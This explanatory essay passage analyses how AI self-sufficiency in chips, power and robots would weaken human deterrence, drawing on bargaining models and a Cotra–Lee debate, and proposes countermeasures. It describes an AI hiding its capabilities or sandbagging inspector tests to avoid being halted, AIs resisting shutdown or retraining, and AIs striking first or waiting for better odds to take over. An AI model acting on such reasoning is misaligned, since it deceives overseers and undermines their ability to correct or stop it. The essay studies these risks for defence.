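In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a completely self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, the population would have to maintain its buildings and power supply. It could grow at first by compressing its models so that more copies fit on the same chips. To keep growing, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new power sources to run them.

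Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on the work AI systems already do as well as the work they could do. If people still built and maintained every power station, an AI that could do this work through robots might run out of electricity before it had enough robots in place.

Cotra adds that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. The stages before full self-sufficiency therefore matter at least as much for deterrence, because each weakens a different threat against the AI.

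| Stage | What the AI can do | Threat that loses force | What can still hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living on stocks | Run on the machines, fuel and parts it already has | An embargo shorter than its buffer time | A long embargo, loss of its workers, strikes |
| Repair | Keep its machines working without outside technicians | Refusal to service them | A chip embargo lasting years, strikes |
| Small workforce | Meet all its needs with robots and a few thousand people whom it pays or coerces | Refusal to trade or work by everyone else | Loss of those few people, strikes |
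| Full self-sufficiency | Maintain and replace everything without people | Withholding of any kind | Strikes |

An AI does not have to go through these stages in order. An AI inside an army could have an obedient workforce from the start and still be unable to make chips.

A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposes a scale of progress toward the last stage. If people left any major industry today, its output would fall to zero. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when some output would continue without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Once AI reached adequacy in chip and power production, a walkout by human workers would slow the AI but not stop it. Observers could easily miss when this happened, because no company would hand over its work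 to machines that could barely do it.

### What destruction could still achieve

A self-sufficient AI would recover from strikes that would permanently weaken a dependent one. In the earlier example, the AI was 40 units worse off after losing its data centers for good. If it could rebuild them in three years, the same strike would leave it only about 11 units worse off. Punishment would therefore become much weaker. Denial would weaken less, because rebuilding over three years does not help an attack that needs the data centers this month.

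Self-sufficiency would also give the AI more to lose. Mines, chip plants and power stations are large and hard to hide, so an AI that had to protect them would offer more targets than one running unnoticed on a stock of accelerators.

Deterrence also requires humans to have working weapons. Planned Obsolescence expects that when AI reaches supremacy in producing AI systems, every country will rely entirely on an automated military. The threat to destroy the AI's factories could then disappear, even if they remained exposed, because humans would no longer command any weapons that could attack them.

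### Ten years or fifty

In a 2026 debate with Lee, Cotra says a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee argues mainly from experience with simpler robots. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and expected to see them everywhere soon. Their maker has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have them. Self-driving taxis from the American company Waymo now work, but they will need years more to replace most taxis. Lee thinks nobody has yet built a humanoid robot that can do what a person can, and he expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first such robot and a world with 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones.

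One reason is that robot hands have a poor sense of touch, which makes it hard to lift an object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots could combine other kinds of sensors, as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to cameras. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. Cotra asks whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows.

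They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep particular machines working. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Lee doubts automating it would be that profitable, since he assumes chip plants have already automated most routine tasks. If he is right, an AI that captured a chip plant might be unable to run it without the staff, who would keep some leverage even after robots could do the manual work.

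The number of people an AI needs affects how easily it could control them. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She can imagine a later population of AI systems that needs millions of robots but only thousands of people, and at that point a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Lee expects the number to stay much higher because the remaining jobs are scattered. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the work robots can't. But he thinks an AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people put up with it.

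Both forecasts are personal judgments about a much harder task than a military AI would face. An AI that needs 16,000 accelerators for a two-year plan does not have to make its own chips from mined quartz. At the failure rates given earlier, a modest stock of spares would last two years, so withholding chips could fail against such an AI decades before Lee's date.

### How fast robots could build robots

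Cotra asks whether Lee would accept a forecast based on steady doubling if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, double their output every year, and none of the robots wears out. The total passes 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 16, both within Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the doubling has begun, since Lee does not think existing humanoids count.

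The timeline also depends on how long the robots last. If each one lasted only a week, the number in working order would reach the same level almost seven years later. Lee is referring to this problem when he says that we can predict falling production costs but not repairability.

Once robots had to do all the work themselves, durability would decide whether their numbers grew at all. Let w be the years of robot work needed to make one new robot, including its share of the mining, chips and electricity. Let L be a robot's working life in years, and a the share of robots assigned to this work. The fleet then grows at a yearly rate of

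a / w − 1 / L

The values below are invented.

| Work per new robot (w) | Working life (L) | Share building robots (a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | All | Doubles in about 10 months |
| 2 years | 5 years | All | Doubles in about 2.3 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | Half | Doubles in about 14 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | All | Shrinks |

The third row is the closest match for a military AI, because robots that guard sites, repair damage or fight can't build other robots while they do so. Attacks would also shorten L. States could therefore slow the AI's growth a great deal without destroying most of its fleet.

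Lee expects automation to cover 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and leave the rest to people. If people did 1 percent of the work in the second row, a fleet that built a million robots a year would need about 20,000 full-time human workers. An AI could pay or coerce 20,000 people more easily than tens of millions, though Lee's point about scattered jobs would still apply.

### Living on salvage

An AI that could not make chips might still survive for a long time on those people had already made. Suppose all humans died and left one capable AI running on a chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centers, and each chip and panel together would run another copy of the AI. The robots could also repair one another and build more robots from scavenged parts. The AI could then take as long as it needed to learn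 to make chips.

Skeptics point out that modern machines depend on modern industry. Without people to run it, the power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and most data centers would stop soon afterward. A data center with its own solar panels and batteries could run without the grid, and the panels can work for about 30 years. Skeptics can then mainly argue that such an AI would be small and would recover slowly.

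The number of solar panels each copy of the AI needs depends on the hardware it runs on. A 400-watt panel produces perhaps 70 watts on average over day and night. At 24 kilowatts per copy, the figure used in the earlier examples, one copy would need about 340 panels. On the eight desktop computers described in the section on dispersal, it would need fewer than 30, roughly what fits on two houses, but it would run much more slowly.

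The AI might also manage with a simpler chip industry than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs down. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws patterns directly onto a wafer with a beam of electrons. It is too slow for mass production, but the equipment may be far easier to build than an EUV machine. An AI without competitors could make up for the slow speed by filling warehouses with this equipment.

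Salvage would make the AI hard to eliminate but would not help it much in a war. The scenario assumes that nobody is hunting the robots, and living people would want the same chips and panels. States could still threaten to reduce an AI with large data centers to a few scattered machines, which would be a severe loss to an AI with ambitious goals but a small one if it cared only about surviving.

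### Why a shrinking lever is dangerous

Humans who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. Goldstein treats such power shifts as a major cause of war and models them with two rounds of bargaining. A side that wins a war in the first round also controls the resources in the second, but if it makes peace instead, it has to bargain again later, when its chance of winning may be lower.

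Suppose each of two rounds is worth 100, war destroys a fifth of that value, and humans have an 80 percent chance of winning now. Fighting now is worth 128 to them over the two rounds. If their chance later falls to 20 percent, they can count on only 16 in the second round. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first round, peace would be worth only 116, so they would fight. If their chance fell only to 50 percent, they could count on 40 in the second round, and a generous offer now could make peace worth up to 140, more than the 128 from fighting.

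Large, sudden shifts are more dangerous than small ones. Building mines and chip plants takes years, which gives both sides time to adjust their terms. An advance in robot software could cause a much faster shift if it made thousands of idle robots useful at once.

Some concessions also shift power by themselves. In Goldstein's example, an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute. Letting an AI run its own repair shops would strengthen it instead. A government that offered this as a reward for restraint could have less to threaten the AI with in the next dispute.

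Mohseni reaches a similar result for the peaceful division of resources. Humans can halt the AI's development after the first period, which keeps the current terms in place. If they let it continue, they bargain again with a more capable and independent AI. They halt if they expect to get less than they have now, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. For example, humans might get 30 of 100 units today but expect only 15 of 300 later. They would halt, although a division of 40 for them and 260 for the AI would be better for both. A binding promise of those 40 units would solve the problem, but only if the AI could not break it after becoming stronger.

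An AI that expects to be halted has a reason to hide its progress. In Mohseni's model, it does so if it would lose less by hiding than the value of continuing times the chance that evaluators miss the deception. If continuing is worth 100 and evaluators catch 70 percent of attempts, the AI hides its abilities whenever it would lose less than 30 by doing so. The result assumes that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such AIs are not too common. It also holds for AIs with good goals, so concealment would not prove hostile intent. Although a new chip plant would be hard to hide, an AI could keep asking the plant's human staff for help to hide that it no longer needed them.

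The AI might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects them to shut it down. Each side could then have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

Growing independence also gives the AI a reason to wait. At the starting values used throughout, acting now is worth 50. Suppose the AI expects that in three years its chance of success will be 0.9 and its chance of being punished only 0.1. Acting then would be worth 86, or about 63 today with an annual discount factor of 0.9. The AI would therefore wait for better odds, and humans might wrongly conclude that their threats were working. But if it saw more than about a 20 percent chance that humans would stop it completely before then, acting now would be better.

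Governments may not act early. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. A factory that gradually replaces its technicians with robots would look harmless too.

### Trade, rights and limits on growth

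*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the problem as a game in which humans and AIs each either attack the other or leave it alone, and only the order of the payoffs matters. An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

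Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000, although peace would give them 3,000. Adding a penalty for AIs that attack does not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down and have no assurance that holding back would prevent it.

Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be shut down would not reliably help either. Humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs only by making humans worse off. They propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans could then give AIs computing power in exchange for services such as medical research, and each trade would benefit both sides.

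In the table, if future trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Each would still attack if it expected the other to attack, so peace would also require each side to believe that the other wanted it.

Self-sufficiency threatens this remedy because, as Mohseni objects, the gains from trade fall to zero as the AI stops depending on humans. Salib and Goldstein reply to this kind of worry with comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party can still be worth trading with because the more productive party's time is better spent elsewhere. They expect trade with humans to stay worthwhile for longer than many people think, but concede that the most powerful AIs might need nothing from humans. Mohseni answers that what humans add must be worth more to the AI than the resources they need to live well.

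The proposal fits an autonomous military AI poorly. Courts can enforce a contract for services only against a party that police can reach. Salib and Goldstein do not think contracts could settle the question of war directly, because a breach on that scale might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. Paying the AI in computing power would also help it become independent sooner, so the trade itself could shift power.

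Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. Slower growth would make the power shift smaller in each round, but a state that had already lost control of its AI could not impose such limits. Mohseni recommends that, while humans can still halt AI development, they build devices that bind AI to future terms, because the AI would dictate the terms of any device built later. No such device exists, and it would have to hold against an AI that might eventually outthink its enforcers.

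### Keeping people necessary

Governments could instead try to preserve the AI's dependence by requiring people to do some of the work it needs. The effect of threatening to stop that work would depend on which work they chose. Stopping fuel deliveries would affect the AI much sooner than stopping chip production, but inspectors would have to watch far more sites to keep deliveries under human control.

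To provide much leverage over an AI, workers would have to know things it did not and be numerous and well protected enough to refuse an order. Workers who follow the AI's instructions through an earpiece provide little leverage if it can replace them with untrained people. A government might therefore have to forbid chip plants from training AI on how their technicians diagnose faults. Companies would resist, because trained staff are already scarce and automating this work could help them build more plants.

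Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. Competition between states would add to the pressure. If one country kept human technicians and its rival did not, the rival might produce more chips and repair its weapons sooner. Both might prefer that everyone keep human technicians, but each would fear being the only one to do so. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to advanced AI encourages competitors to keep lowering their safety standards, and a rule requiring human technicians would put a country that followed it at a significant disadvantage.

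Chip production is the most promising place for an agreement because so few suppliers are involved. The Dutch government could, for example, allow ASML to sell EUV machines only to plants that leave maintenance to human crews. China would have to accept a similar rule for its own supply chain, or it would gain from everyone else's restraint.

Governments would also need to know how much the AI still depended on human industry. Mohseni recommends monitoring this dependence alongside capability, and Cotra would like a detailed map of which steps in AI production still need people. Inspectors could test a plant by sending its staff home for a day and measuring the fall in output. An AI that ran the plant might deliberately let output fall further than necessary, so inspectors would have to repeat the test without warning and compare plants run by different systems.

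A state could also preserve its ability to destroy, which Mohseni identifies as the only leverage left once AI no longer needs humans. It could keep some aircraft, missiles and communications that people operate without AI. These would be slower than automated forces, but the state could keep a small number of them alongside a larger automated force. Doing so would reduce its competitiveness much less than keeping its whole chip industry dependent on human labor.
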